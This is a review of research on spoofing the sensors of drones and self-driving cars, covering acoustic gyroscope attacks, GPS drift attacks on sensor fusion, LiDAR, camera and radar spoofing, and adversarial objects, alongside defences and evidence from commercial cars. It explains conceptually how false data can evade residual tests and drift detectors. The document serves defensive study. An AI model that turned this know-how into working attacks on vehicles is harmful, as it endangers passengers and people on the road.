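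*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson et al., 2016) describes an attack on optical flow. According to Trippel et al., the attack used intense light to control a drone's sideways motion. Steering with light is simpler than steering with sound because the attacker sets the direction directly and does not have to match a sampling rate. As with a phantom, the system mistakes a pattern of light for something solid.

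The attack should work best over a plain floor in dim light, because the pattern has to stand out from the floor's real texture. Suppose N points in the image belong to the floor and M to the pattern, which moves at velocity w relative to the floor. Software that averages all the points makes an error of Mw/(N + M). Software that follows the largest group of points moving together ignores the pattern until M exceeds N.

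### Protecting the sensors

Shielding reduces the sound that reaches the chip. Son and colleagues tried a paper box, an acrylic panel, an aluminium plate and foam. All four performed about equally well, reducing the disturbance to 24%, 16% and 60% of its original size on the gyroscope's three axes. In a simulation of the drone that fell, 37% of the original disturbance was enough to swing every rotor command between its limits. The shielding would have brought two axes below that level, but a louder or closer source could raise them above it again. Tu and colleagues cite tests on seven gyroscopes in which 12 mm of metallic cloth reduced the disturbance by 65% to 90%. Shielding also takes up space and can trap heat.

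An ordinary casing does not reliably protect a sensor. Son and colleagues expected the iPhone 5S's compact casing to prevent the attack, but Tu and colleagues later affected that phone's gyroscope from up to 5.6 m away.

Manufacturers can fix the weakness inside the sensor with a better filter before the converter and an amplifier that tolerates stronger signals. They can also use stiffer springs, which raise the mass's resonant frequency and make it easier to filter out. But stiffer springs make the sensor less sensitive, because doubling the resonant frequency reduces the movement of the mass to a quarter.

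Trippel and colleagues tested two sampling changes on two analogue accelerometers. One takes two samples half a vibration period apart and averages them. If the true reading is s and the sound adds x to one sample, it adds about −x to the other, so the average is about s. The other change delays each sample by a random amount and averages several samples. Both greatly weakened the false signal. Neither works if the amplifier is overloaded, and both require software control over the converter's timing.

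Random sampling protects better against steering than against disruption. It turns a constant offset into noise, and averaging N samples reduces that noise only by a factor of about √N. Reducing it to a quarter takes 16 samples, or 16 milliseconds at 1,000 samples per second, and PX4's innermost loop runs six times in that period. Tu and colleagues proposed varying the sampling rate instead, so that the attacker cannot predict the false frequency, but they did not test this.

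A drone can also carry several IMUs with different resonant frequencies, so that a single tone disturbs only one of them. Tu and colleagues consider attacking several sensors at once harder but still possible. This defense may not help against electromagnetic interference if all the IMUs connect to the same control unit through similar wiring.

*Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) focuses on recovering from an acoustic attack instead of keeping the sound out. Recovery has to happen before the false reading reaches the motors, and the paper traces the reading's path to them through the converter, the digital filter and the sensor fusion software. The measurements of shielding and altered sampling, by contrast, come from bench tests of individual sensors, most of them a decade old, and do not show whether a drone with the same protection would stay in the air.

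## What consistency checks and sensor fusion can and cannot detect

A machine with several sensors can compare their readings. If the satellite receiver places a car in a field while the LiDAR scan matches the walls of a street, at least one of them is wrong. Several of the defences described so far make such comparisons. ISD-SLAM, for example, checks LiDAR positions against wheel and inertial data. How well these defences protect the machine depends mainly on how many sensors measure the same quantity and how many an attacker can falsify at once.

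### The residual test

A common check compares each measurement with the value that the state estimate predicts for it. The difference between the two is the residual. In the standard linear model,

z = Hx + e,

z is a list of m measurements, x a list of n unknown state variables and e the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each measurement depends on the state. The least-squares estimate is the state that makes the weighted sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

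x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

W is a diagonal matrix that gives precise sensors more weight. The residuals are r = z − Hx̂, and the software raises an alarm if ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose three equally precise sensors measure the distance to a stopped car and report 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 m. The least-squares estimate of the distance is the mean of the readings, since they have equal weight. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 6 m to one, two or all three readings.

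| Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (m) | Overall size (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.14 |
| 10.1, 9.9, **16.0** | 12.0 | −1.9, −2.1, 4.0 | 4.90 |
| 10.1, **15.9**, **16.0** | 14.0 | −3.9, 1.9, 2.0 | 4.78 |
| **16.1**, **15.9**, **16.0** | 16.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.14 |

With one false reading, the residuals are large and the false reading has the largest. Software that discards it gets back to 10.0 m.

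With two false readings, the alarm still goes off, but the correct reading has the largest residual. Software that discards the reading with the largest residual therefore keeps the two false ones, 15.9 and 16.0 m, and averages them to 15.95 m, with residuals of only 0.05 m. When all three readings are false, the residuals are the same as before the attack.

The car in the earlier example needs about 14 m to stop from 40 km/h, and another car is 10 m ahead. The first car's rule checker would make it brake if the estimated distance were 10 or 12 m, but would let it continue if the estimate were about 16 m.

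The test limits how far an attacker can move the estimate by spoofing a single sensor. Adding s to one of the three readings moves their mean, which is the estimate, by s/3 and, ignoring ordinary noise, produces residuals with an overall size of about 0.82s. If each sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a threshold of 0.30 m causes a false alarm in 1% of checks. An attacker who stays below that threshold can move the estimate by only about 0.12 m.

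At ten checks per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.53 m reduces this to about one every 28 hours but also lets the attacker move the estimate by 21 cm.

### False data that leave the residuals unchanged

The last row of the table is an example of a general result about power grids. Control centres estimate a grid's state from meter readings, using the same linear model and residual test. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can introduce errors that the test does not detect. Their 2011 journal version gives the full proof.

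Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the measurements. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹ and HᵀWH cancel. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which are the original residuals. The estimate moves by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, and no threshold helps. The attacker has changed each reading by exactly the amount it would have changed if the true state had moved by c. In the example with three distance sensors, H is a column of three ones and c is 6 m.

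The attacker does not always have to falsify every sensor, because some sensors may not respond to the change, and their entries in Hc are zero. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n measurements can always construct some undetectable attack. For three measurements of one distance, m − n is 2, so the attacker would need to control all three.

Sometimes an attacker needs to falsify far fewer sensors. Suppose the car also estimates its own speed, using only one sensor. At any given moment, falsifying that sensor alone changes the estimated speed without affecting the distance residuals, which can be enough to get an action wrongly permitted.

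The same thing happens in large systems. Liu and colleagues simulated a test grid with 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed to falsify only 10 of them to change one chosen state variable by a chosen amount. The total number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect a particular quantity.

To attack a power grid, an attacker has to know the measurement matrix H, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to alter readings from protected meters. A car's sensor layout changes much less and is probably similar across cars of the same model. But a sensor spoofer has to produce the right false readings from outside the machine, often with imprecise control, as the scattered points in the LiDAR experiments showed.

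Many vehicle sensors also respond non-linearly to the state. If h(x) gives the measurements for state x, then to make state x look like x + c, the attacker has to add h(x + c) − h(x), which depends on the true state. The attacker therefore has to track the machine closely, as someone steering a drone by GPS spoofing does.

### Why recovery requires a majority

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when software can recover the true state despite false readings of any size. In the paper's model, the state x changes to Ax at each time step, and p sensors report Cx plus whatever the attacker adds. The attacker controls at most q sensors, which stay the same throughout.

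After T steps, recovery is guaranteed if and only if every non-zero difference v between two possible states satisfies

|supp(Cv) ∪ supp(CAv) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹v)| > 2q.

Here the superscript T − 1 is a power of A, and supp is the set of sensors with nonzero entries. The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at some point during the T steps, and this count must be greater than 2q.

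Suppose exactly 2q sensors respond to the difference between state A and state B. Half give readings that fit A, and the other half give readings that fit B. The machine may be in state A with the second half falsified, or in state B with the first half falsified. Both explanations require q falsified sensors and produce the same data, so no software can tell which is right.

Recovery is therefore guaranteed only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Software can tolerate one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all pairs of matrices A and C reach this maximum.

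That last result is less reassuring for a car, because each of its sensors measures only some quantities. For example, if an attacker falsifies the only camera facing a traffic light, adding LiDARs won't help recover the colour. Engineers therefore have to apply the bound to each quantity separately.

Detecting a false reading requires less redundancy than correcting it. To avoid an alarm, the false state has to match every reading the attacker does not control, so one correct sensor may be enough to expose it if its reading would differ between the true and false states. In the table, the alarm went off when two of the three readings were false, although the software could not identify which two. The car could then slow down instead of choosing a reading, which reduces the risk of wrongly permitting an action. But an attacker could trigger the same response to stop the car.

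The software also needs a suitable method to reach the bound. The mean in the table does not tolerate even one false reading, but the median does, giving 10.1 m with one false reading and 15.9 m with two. Fawzi and colleagues describe a more general method, which searches for the smallest set of falsified sensors that could explain the data. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of sensors, though a machine with 12 sensors has only 4,096 possible sets.

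The theorem assumes a linear model and noiseless measurements. It also counts falsified sensors, not attackers. One spoofer affected both GPS antennas on the yacht *White Rose*, so the second antenna added no independent information about position. Placing a second identical sensor beside the first may therefore help against attacks that affect only one of them, but not against attacks that affect both.

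### Errors that grow slowly

A residual test can also miss a false signal that changes gradually, because the estimate follows it. Suppose a machine is standing still and updates its position at each step by

x̂ₖ = x̂ₖ₋₁ + K(zₖ − x̂ₖ₋₁).

The term in brackets is the residual, and the gain K is the share of it that the filter adds to the estimate. An attacker now adds an offset that grows by d at every step. Each update removes a share K of the current residual, while the attacker adds d to the next one, so

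rₖ₊₁ = (1 − K)rₖ + d.

The residual stops growing at r = d/K, where the two effects balance. With K = 0.2 and d = 0.05 m, this limit is 0.25 m. After 100 steps, the false offset is 5 m and the estimate has moved by about 4.8 m, but the residual has never exceeded 0.25 m.

An alarm threshold of 0.5 m would catch a sudden 5 m jump but never this drift. In general, a threshold of τ lets through any steady drift of up to Kτ per step, which is 10 cm here. A lower gain makes the same drift easier to detect because the residual grows larger, rising towards 1 m with K = 0.05. But the filter then relies more on its own prediction of the machine's motion and takes longer to correct errors in that prediction.

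A detector can also average residuals over a longer period. Ordinary noise averages out, but a steady drift shifts the residuals all in the same direction. If independent noise normally scatters the residuals by 0.25 m around zero, the average of 25 of them should scatter by only 0.05 m, so a persistent average of 0.25 m would stand out.

The attacker can respond by making the false readings drift more slowly. The software also has to tolerate persistent errors from real sensors and their surroundings, such as those caused by ocean currents in the yacht experiment.

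### GPS spoofing against a fused position

The calculation above assumes that no other sensor corrects the false position, but self-driving cars usually have other sources that do. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether GPS spoofing could still move the estimated position far enough to be dangerous. It studied the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo, which uses GPS once per second, LiDAR map matching five times per second and an IMU 200 times per second. The software's published accuracy is 5.4 cm.

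The software is a Kalman filter, which adjusts its gain according to how uncertain it is. For a single coordinate, the gain is

K = P/(P + R),

where P is the variance of the predicted position and R the variance of the new measurement. A measurement therefore has more influence when the prediction is uncertain or the sensor reports high precision. The filter also tests for outliers. It treats a measurement as suspect if the squared residual divided by P + R exceeds a limit, typically 3.841, which corresponds to about two standard deviations.

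Shen and colleagues considered an attack in which a car with a GPS spoofer follows the victim and tracks its position. As with the drone and the yacht, the victim corrects for the false drift and so goes off course in the opposite direction. A sideways error of 0.895 m is enough to take the victim off a local road, and 1.945 m is enough to take it off a highway. On a local road, an error of 2.405 m is enough to put it in the opposite lane.

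The researchers first looked for the largest error that spoofing could cause in any ten-second window of a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, trying offsets of up to 10 m on either side. In 76% of the windows, fusion kept the error below 0.895 m even under the most effective sequence. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, no error exceeded 7.6 cm. The first false GPS reading could move the estimate by about 6 cm at most, and the LiDAR corrected it five times before the next reading arrived.

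But in 14% of the windows from the real recording, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues found that this was most likely when the filter's position uncertainty and the LiDAR matching's reported uncertainty were both high.

This uncertainty affects how much error remains when the next false GPS reading arrives. If each LiDAR update removes half of the error, 3% remains after five updates, compared with 59% if each removes only a tenth. The error can then build up until the correct LiDAR position looks like an outlier and no longer corrects the estimate, leaving the false GPS signal to determine the position. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

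As in the example with two false distance readings, the software rejects the correct measurement, but here the attacker has falsified only one source. The half-of-sensors bound helps explain why one can be enough. The IMU measures changes in motion, so it cannot distinguish two parallel paths a fixed distance apart. Only GPS and LiDAR map matching measure absolute position, and recovery is not guaranteed when one of those two is false.

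Shen and colleagues developed FusionRipper, an attack that detects when the filter is vulnerable and then increases the false offset exponentially. They tested it on six recordings of real sensor data, with attacks lasting up to two minutes. With suitable settings, it produced an off-road error in at least 97% of attempts on every recording and a wrong-way error in at least 91.3%. On average, it took less than 35 seconds.

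Those figures apply when good attack settings are already known. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, through a procedure lasting up to half a day, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Modelling the victim's steering response changed the success rates by less than 4%. All of these results come from recorded data, and the researchers did not drive a car off a road.

In the type of design studied, the software that detects obstacles does not check whether the car is in its lane. A camera that tracks lane markings could provide a third measurement of sideways position. With three independent sources, software could in principle recover from a false GPS signal, as long as it didn't weight GPS so heavily that the false signal overrode the other two.

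### Choosing between false obstacles and missed ones

Suppose a car has N sensors that each report either an obstacle or a clear road, and it brakes if at least k report an obstacle. An attacker has to falsify k sensors to create a false obstacle and N − k + 1 to hide a real one. The table shows the numbers for three sensors.

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears in | Sensors to falsify to add an obstacle | Sensors to falsify to hide an obstacle |
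|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 1 | 3 |
| At least two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to N + 1, so a stricter rule makes wrongful vetoes harder to cause and wrongful permissions easier. Only another independent sensor can make one attack harder without making the other easier. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian followed something like the first rule, since its camera alone was enough to make it brake.

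Actual fusion software is more complicated because it weighs confidence, position and size, often with a neural network. Such a network may need data from both sensors even when one should be enough. In the LiDAR removal tests described earlier, three detectors that combined camera and LiDAR data missed nearly all vehicles whose LiDAR points had been removed, although the camera images were intact.

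Sensors can also appear to agree because they measure different things. A camera gives an object's direction accurately but its distance only indirectly. False LiDAR points along the line of sight to a real car can therefore match the camera's detection while giving the wrong distance. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues used this weakness in their "frustum attack", named after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to a box in a camera image.

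The car's apparent size provides a partial check on its distance. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 120 pixels wide at 15 m and 90 pixels wide at 20 m. Because vehicles differ in width, this check can reveal a large error but not a small one.

### One object that both sensors miss

An attacker may not need a separate method for each sensor. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed solid objects that neither the camera software nor the LiDAR software detected. The sensors measure these objects correctly, so this is not sensor spoofing, but it tests the assumption that a camera and a LiDAR will not both fail on the same obstacle.

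A change in an object's shape affects both its outline in the image and the positions of its LiDAR points. The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface step by step until both detectors missed it. In the main tests, they moved points on the surface by an average of about 3.4 cm, so the cone looked slightly worn or damaged. Random changes of a similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain why the detectors missed the cone.

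In the study, an attack counted as successful only if the LiDAR detector and the camera detector both missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

| Test | Sensors | Modified object | Ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added digitally to 100 KITTI scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Missed in 91–100% of scenes | Always detected |
| Full-size cube on a road | LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 scans | Detected in 84 of 99 scans |
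| Cone at 1:6.67 scale in a laboratory | Camera and LiDAR | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Detected at 19 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Camera and LiDAR | Hit in all 100 runs | Never hit |

The KITTI tests covered three types of object and four pairs of detectors. The toy car was the hardest to hide, while the cone and the bench were hidden in every scene. When the attack method accounted for changes in viewpoint, the cone also stayed hidden in more than 95% of cases at simulated distances of 5 to 35 m, so the effect was not limited to one carefully chosen position.

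The physical evidence is weaker than the simulated evidence. The researchers lost access to their test car before they could test the camera on it, so only the miniature experiment used both real sensors. The miniature cone stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 m from the car, too close for a car at normal speed to stop.

The attack also required detailed knowledge of the detectors. An object designed for one pair of detectors succeeded against another pair about 75% of the time on average. The researchers did not include radar in the fusion, and they note that automatic emergency braking based on radar or ultrasonic sensors could still prevent a crash, though such systems sometimes fail.

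### More than one LiDAR

Many self-driving cars have several LiDARs with overlapping views, but most spoofing experiments attack a single one. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh et al., 2025) simulated cars with one, two and three LiDARs using Autoware, which merges the point clouds before it looks for objects. If the attack removes an obstacle's points from one cloud, the other LiDARs can still supply them.

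In the two-LiDAR setup, the second LiDAR sat about 7 cm above or below the first. In the three-LiDAR setup, the extra LiDARs sat about 55 cm to either side of the central one. The researchers generated 3,115 scenes in a digital copy of Tokyo's Shinjuku district and attacked only the central LiDAR. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points 1 to 3 m further back. The other deleted the points in a sector up to 40° wide, as in the removal attack that places points too close to the sensor.

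The table shows how much the extra LiDARs reduced each attack's success rate at hiding vehicles when the attack was at its strongest, compared with a car with one LiDAR.

| Attack | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| Points moved back | About 75% | About 83% |
| Sector deleted | About 65% | About 83% |

For example, an 83% reduction would lower an attack's success rate from 90% against one LiDAR to about 15%. In the test with displaced points, the detector found only about 30% of the vehicles when it used one LiDAR, but more than 99% when it used two or three.

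The results for pedestrians are inconclusive. With one LiDAR, the detector found fewer than 5% of them even without an attack, so an attack had few detections to remove. Lee and colleagues think this was because the detector had not been trained on the simulator's pedestrian model.

The study did not test simultaneous attacks on several LiDARs. To hide an object, an attacker would need to affect every LiDAR that can detect it. Attacks that depend on precise timing would have to synchronise with each sensor separately. High-frequency removal does not need synchronisation, so a beam wide enough to cover two sensors 7 cm apart might disrupt both. Sensors further apart should be harder to attack together.

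Merging the point clouds offers less protection against false obstacles, because false points from one LiDAR remain in the merged cloud. The effect is much like having the car brake if any one sensor reports something. The software could check for conflicts between the clouds before merging them, such as one LiDAR reporting a car while another measures the road behind it through the same space.

Mirrors would be harder to expose by comparing LiDARs, because the mirror image stays in one place and two LiDARs that both see it should put the false points in the same spot. Extra LiDARs help most when an attack affects only one of them, and a different type of sensor may be needed when it affects them all.

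### Radar

Radar is a natural check on LiDAR and cameras because it measures distance directly and uses radio waves instead of light. A laser aimed at a LiDAR or a picture projected on the road should not give it a false echo. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues list studies in which researchers spoofed car radars, making them report objects that did not exist, lose real ones, or place objects at the wrong distance or angle.

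Many car radars send a signal whose frequency rises steadily at a known rate S. Ignoring Doppler shift, an echo that returns after a delay Δt differs in frequency by SΔt from the signal the radar is then sending. The radar calculates distance from this difference, so a false signal with a suitable delay or frequency shift appears as an object at a false distance.

Some attacks in the survey require advance knowledge of the radar's signal. In others, the attacker estimates the signal's pattern from earlier transmissions. Passive tags made of specially structured materials can also create false objects or hide real ones without transmitting anything.

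A radar spoofer cannot be too far from the car, because its signals weaken with distance. Hiding an object usually requires jamming the radar with signals strong enough to overload it, which may leave detectable interference. Shifting an object's apparent position requires a continuous series of false signals, and falsifying its direction also requires precise control of the signal's angle.

Radar also allows a consistency check within a single sensor, because it measures speed separately from distance. If an object's distance falls by 10 m every second, its Doppler shift should correspond to an approach at 10 m/s. A spoofer that falsifies only the distance would fail this check. One that falsifies both consistently would pass, because the check only tests whether the measurements agree with each other. Adding Hc to the measurements leaves the residuals unchanged for the same reason.

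In their analysis of how sensor errors spread, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that radar spoofing affects a car's driving decisions when the car relies on radar alone. The studies therefore show that an attacker can falsify radar readings, but not that the false readings would pass a comparison with a camera and a LiDAR. To pass it, the attacker would have to make the same obstacle appear, with the same position and speed, in all the sensors that the fusion software relies on, or hide it from all of them at once. This is much harder than falsifying one sensor, but agreement between sensors does not prove that their readings are true.

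## How far the demonstrations carry over to machines in use

A false sensor reading does no harm unless it changes how the machine moves, and an attack can fail at any stage between the sensor and the brakes. In their review covering radar spoofing, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced published attacks through all these stages and concluded that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the whole machine will cause harm.

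### From a false reading to the brakes

The researchers drew an error-propagation graph for each attack. Its nodes represent physical attacks (such as laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR), software errors (such as a false detection), and physical consequences (such as a collision). Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to continue. The condition on one arrow might be that the fusion software gives the LiDAR priority over the camera, and on another that the false object is close to the car.

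The nodes also have rough ratings for precision (how well the attacker controls the error) and continuity (how reliably the error recurs in successive frames, which are scans or images). An error normally takes its ratings from the error before it, but some rules change them. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity. Tracking software can raise that rating to high because it keeps an object on its list through a few missed detections.

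If a spoofer creates a false car in front of a real one, then on the direct path through the graph, the LiDAR detector reports the false car and the planner brakes hard. This works only if the false car is close. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to fake a car that close against modern sensors and robust detectors, especially within 5 m, because a nearby car returns many points across a wide angle.

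A false car that is further away can cause braking if it appears to move. For example, if it first appears 40 m ahead and the spoofer brings it 1 m closer with each of ten scans per second, the tracking software measures a closing speed of 10 m/s. Prediction software, which extrapolates the paths of nearby objects, then calculates that the false car will be 10 m away three seconds later. The planner may brake for that predicted position while the false car is still far away.

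The spoofer has to sustain this movement over many scans and control it fairly well. In Sato and colleagues' laboratory tests, false shapes moved back and forth by about 35 cm between scans. That would cause a speed error of 3.5 m/s if the tracker compared only two successive scans, but only about 0.35 m/s if it measured speed over a full second.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing spoofing techniques can meet these requirements, but they do not report trying this path on a car. The result would also depend on the driving software. Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Earlier attacks exploited a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack designed for that predictor may therefore have no effect on an ordinary marked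 road.

The graphs depend on expert judgement and give no probability that an attack will succeed. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists each assessed one graph, for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty. The review also assumes separate modules for perception, planning and control, so it does not cover cars that use a single neural network for the whole task.

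### What an attack needs to survive

Attackers often calculate a false signal in advance, but weather, lighting and the car's movement change what the sensor receives on the road, which makes the attack less precise. Some attacks need little precision, such as delaying a detector's output, which doesn't require the attacker to place an object in a particular spot.

Keeping an obstacle hidden is harder than one would expect from success rates for single scans, because even a brief failure can reveal it. Tracking software adds to the difficulty, since it may retain the obstacle through scans that miss it. Tracking helps attacks that inject a false object, however, because it retains that object between successful scans.

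An error usually has to be close to the car to cause braking or a collision, but sensors measure close objects in the most detail. One attack that Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed used physical objects to hide things from LiDAR at distances down to 5 m, but it was less effective at shorter distances. In the road tests at 60 km/h, spoofing also hid the pedestrian less reliably at short range. Laser and infrared attacks on cameras also work less well on close objects, which cover more pixels and show more features.

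Many studies assume that the attacker knows the target system in detail. In one, the researchers calculated false GPS signals from the victim's own LiDAR data, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues think a real attacker is unlikely to have. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that the studies of LiDAR and radar attacks mostly assumed full knowledge of the system. Attacks without inside knowledge were largely confined to cameras.

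The false data must also still mislead the machine after sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation under fusion. The other 55 may still work on a car that combines sensors, but their published success rates do not show whether they would. Khan and colleagues found a similar gap in research on defences. Sixteen of the 48 papers they reviewed proposed defences based on fusion, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. The two reviews cover many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

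An error that reaches the planner may still do no harm. A missed stop sign causes a collision only if other traffic is crossing, and a late detection matters only at certain relative speeds. An attacker has to create these conditions or wait for them.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

The study that most directly compares published attack results with tests on products used printed patterns on traffic signs rather than sensor spoofing. It shows how much an attack's success rate can change between a detector tested alone and a car.

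In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers to stop a detector from recognising a sign. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers computed the sticker patterns on two publicly available detection models, then tried them on the cars.

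One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits, making five functions to test. The researchers tested each function against three attacks, using two models for each attack, and drove each of the 30 combinations three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved the same car's stop sign recognition. The attacks' average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers when they transferred the attacks to unfamiliar models.

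Wang and colleagues think one reason may be how the cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed that place, however long it had been hidden. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a missing object for less than three seconds.

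To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise and store it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works with probability x at each, independently, the chances of success are

P_hide = xᵐ and P_create = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the detector in each image, independently of the others, and the machine takes five images. Hiding a sign in all five succeeds about 3% of the time, while creating a false sign in at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. A test that averages results over individual images would rate both attacks at 50%.

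The researchers also applied this kind of calculation to the attacks' success rates against the models the patterns were designed for. The table shows the results for hiding a stop sign.

| Attack | Average over single images | Estimated for a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory cannot fully explain the road results. One of the four cars showed no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the car that missed stop signs did have memory.

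The tests also made signs unusually easy for the cars to recognise, because the researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the limit on the car park roof they used. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 m to the sign at that speed, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h), so hiding a sign might be easier in normal traffic. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional success in any one combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make a high overall success rate very unlikely.

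Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars. They reasoned that memory would make a phantom sign more dangerous, because a car that briefly recognises a projected speed limit could remember it until passing that location.

### Evidence for each sensor

The table compares the strongest kinds of evidence from research and from hostile use. "Unclear" means that the available evidence does not settle the question, not that the answer is "never".

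| Sensor | Laboratory or recorded data | Moving machine | Commercial product | Hostile use outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | False objects added, real ones hidden | Pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h; small vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h | Commercial sensors on test vehicles | Unclear |
| Camera, phantoms | About 90% success against sign detectors | Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a sign on a screen | The same Tesla; false speed limits on a Mobileye device | Unclear |
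| Camera, direct interference | Blinding, blur, stripes and false depth | Light made a drone drift | Mobileye camera blinded indoors | Lasers aimed at a police drone; effect on its sensors unclear |
| Radar | False, missing and displaced objects | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Satellite navigation | Fused car position shifted off the road | Drone forced down; yacht moved off course | The yacht's own receivers | False positions on civil aircraft |
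| Inertial sensors | False readings from 17 of 20 accelerometer models | Drone fell with a loudspeaker 10 cm from its gyroscope | Phones and self-balancing vehicles affected in bench tests | Unclear |

Only satellite navigation has well-established cases in every column. A likely reason is that the attacker does not have to aim at a particular sensor. One transmitter can affect every receiver within range, while a LiDAR spoofer has to keep a narrow beam on a moving target. An attacker who wants to disrupt air traffic also doesn't need to choose each aircraft's false position precisely.

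In the camera case, demonstrators at protests in Santiago, Chile, on 12 November 2019 pointed dozens of lasers at a police drone, which veered and then dropped from the sky. *Protesters use lasers to tackle heavily armed police and bring down drone* (Stubley, 2019) describes interference with the drone's sensors only as a possible cause. The lasers appear to have been ordinary pointers, according to *How Chilean Protesters Took Down a Drone With Standard Laser Pointers* (Nextgov, 2019).

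Futurism's *Drag And Drop*, citing Nextgov, reports that the lasers may have blinded the human pilot's camera or disturbed the drone's altitude sensors, forcing an emergency descent. According to *Chile*, an account on a laser-safety website, the operator may also have chosen to land. If the pilot only lost the picture, the attack was jamming, and the drone's own state estimate may have been correct throughout.

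It remains unclear whether anyone has carried out a hostile spoofing attack on LiDAR or on cameras in road vehicles. The two academic reviews report no such incidents, but they cover published research, so this does not show that none have occurred. A brief attack might also leave little evidence, since a car that brakes for a false obstacle looks much like one making an ordinary detection error.

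### Whether the practical barriers are falling

LiDAR research best supports the view that the barriers are falling. Sato and colleagues designed their tracking and aiming system to move beyond controlled experiments to high speeds and long distances, and they tested it on the road at 60 km/h. Nagata and colleagues claim the first real-world spoofing attack on a LiDAR-equipped robot's self-positioning during long-distance travel. Each study overcame a limitation that had made earlier attacks look impractical.

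Khan and colleagues add that fusion gives attackers another target, the software that reconciles conflicting sensor readings. They simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to create a false object, which the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They did not carry out the attack physically.

Driving software can also magnify a small error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed this on recordings from nuScenes:

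- When they switched an object's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting its path.
- When they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- When they shifted the car's own estimated position by less than a metre, the prediction software expected another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

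The researchers altered the data directly, so their results show what such errors can do but not whether an attacker could produce them on the road.

The opposing argument is that most published success rates measure the effect on a sensor or a detector, and are weak evidence of harm. The tests on commercial cars support this argument, as does the fact that few attacks have been tested on systems that combine data from several sensors. Khan and colleagues also found that most of the studies they reviewed used simulations or existing datasets, and only some included physical tests.

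Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both the high-speed LiDAR study and the study of commercial sign recognition, so these positions do not come from opposing groups of researchers. The results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A spoofer can get much better at falsifying a sensor's readings while its effect on a complete car remains unknown.

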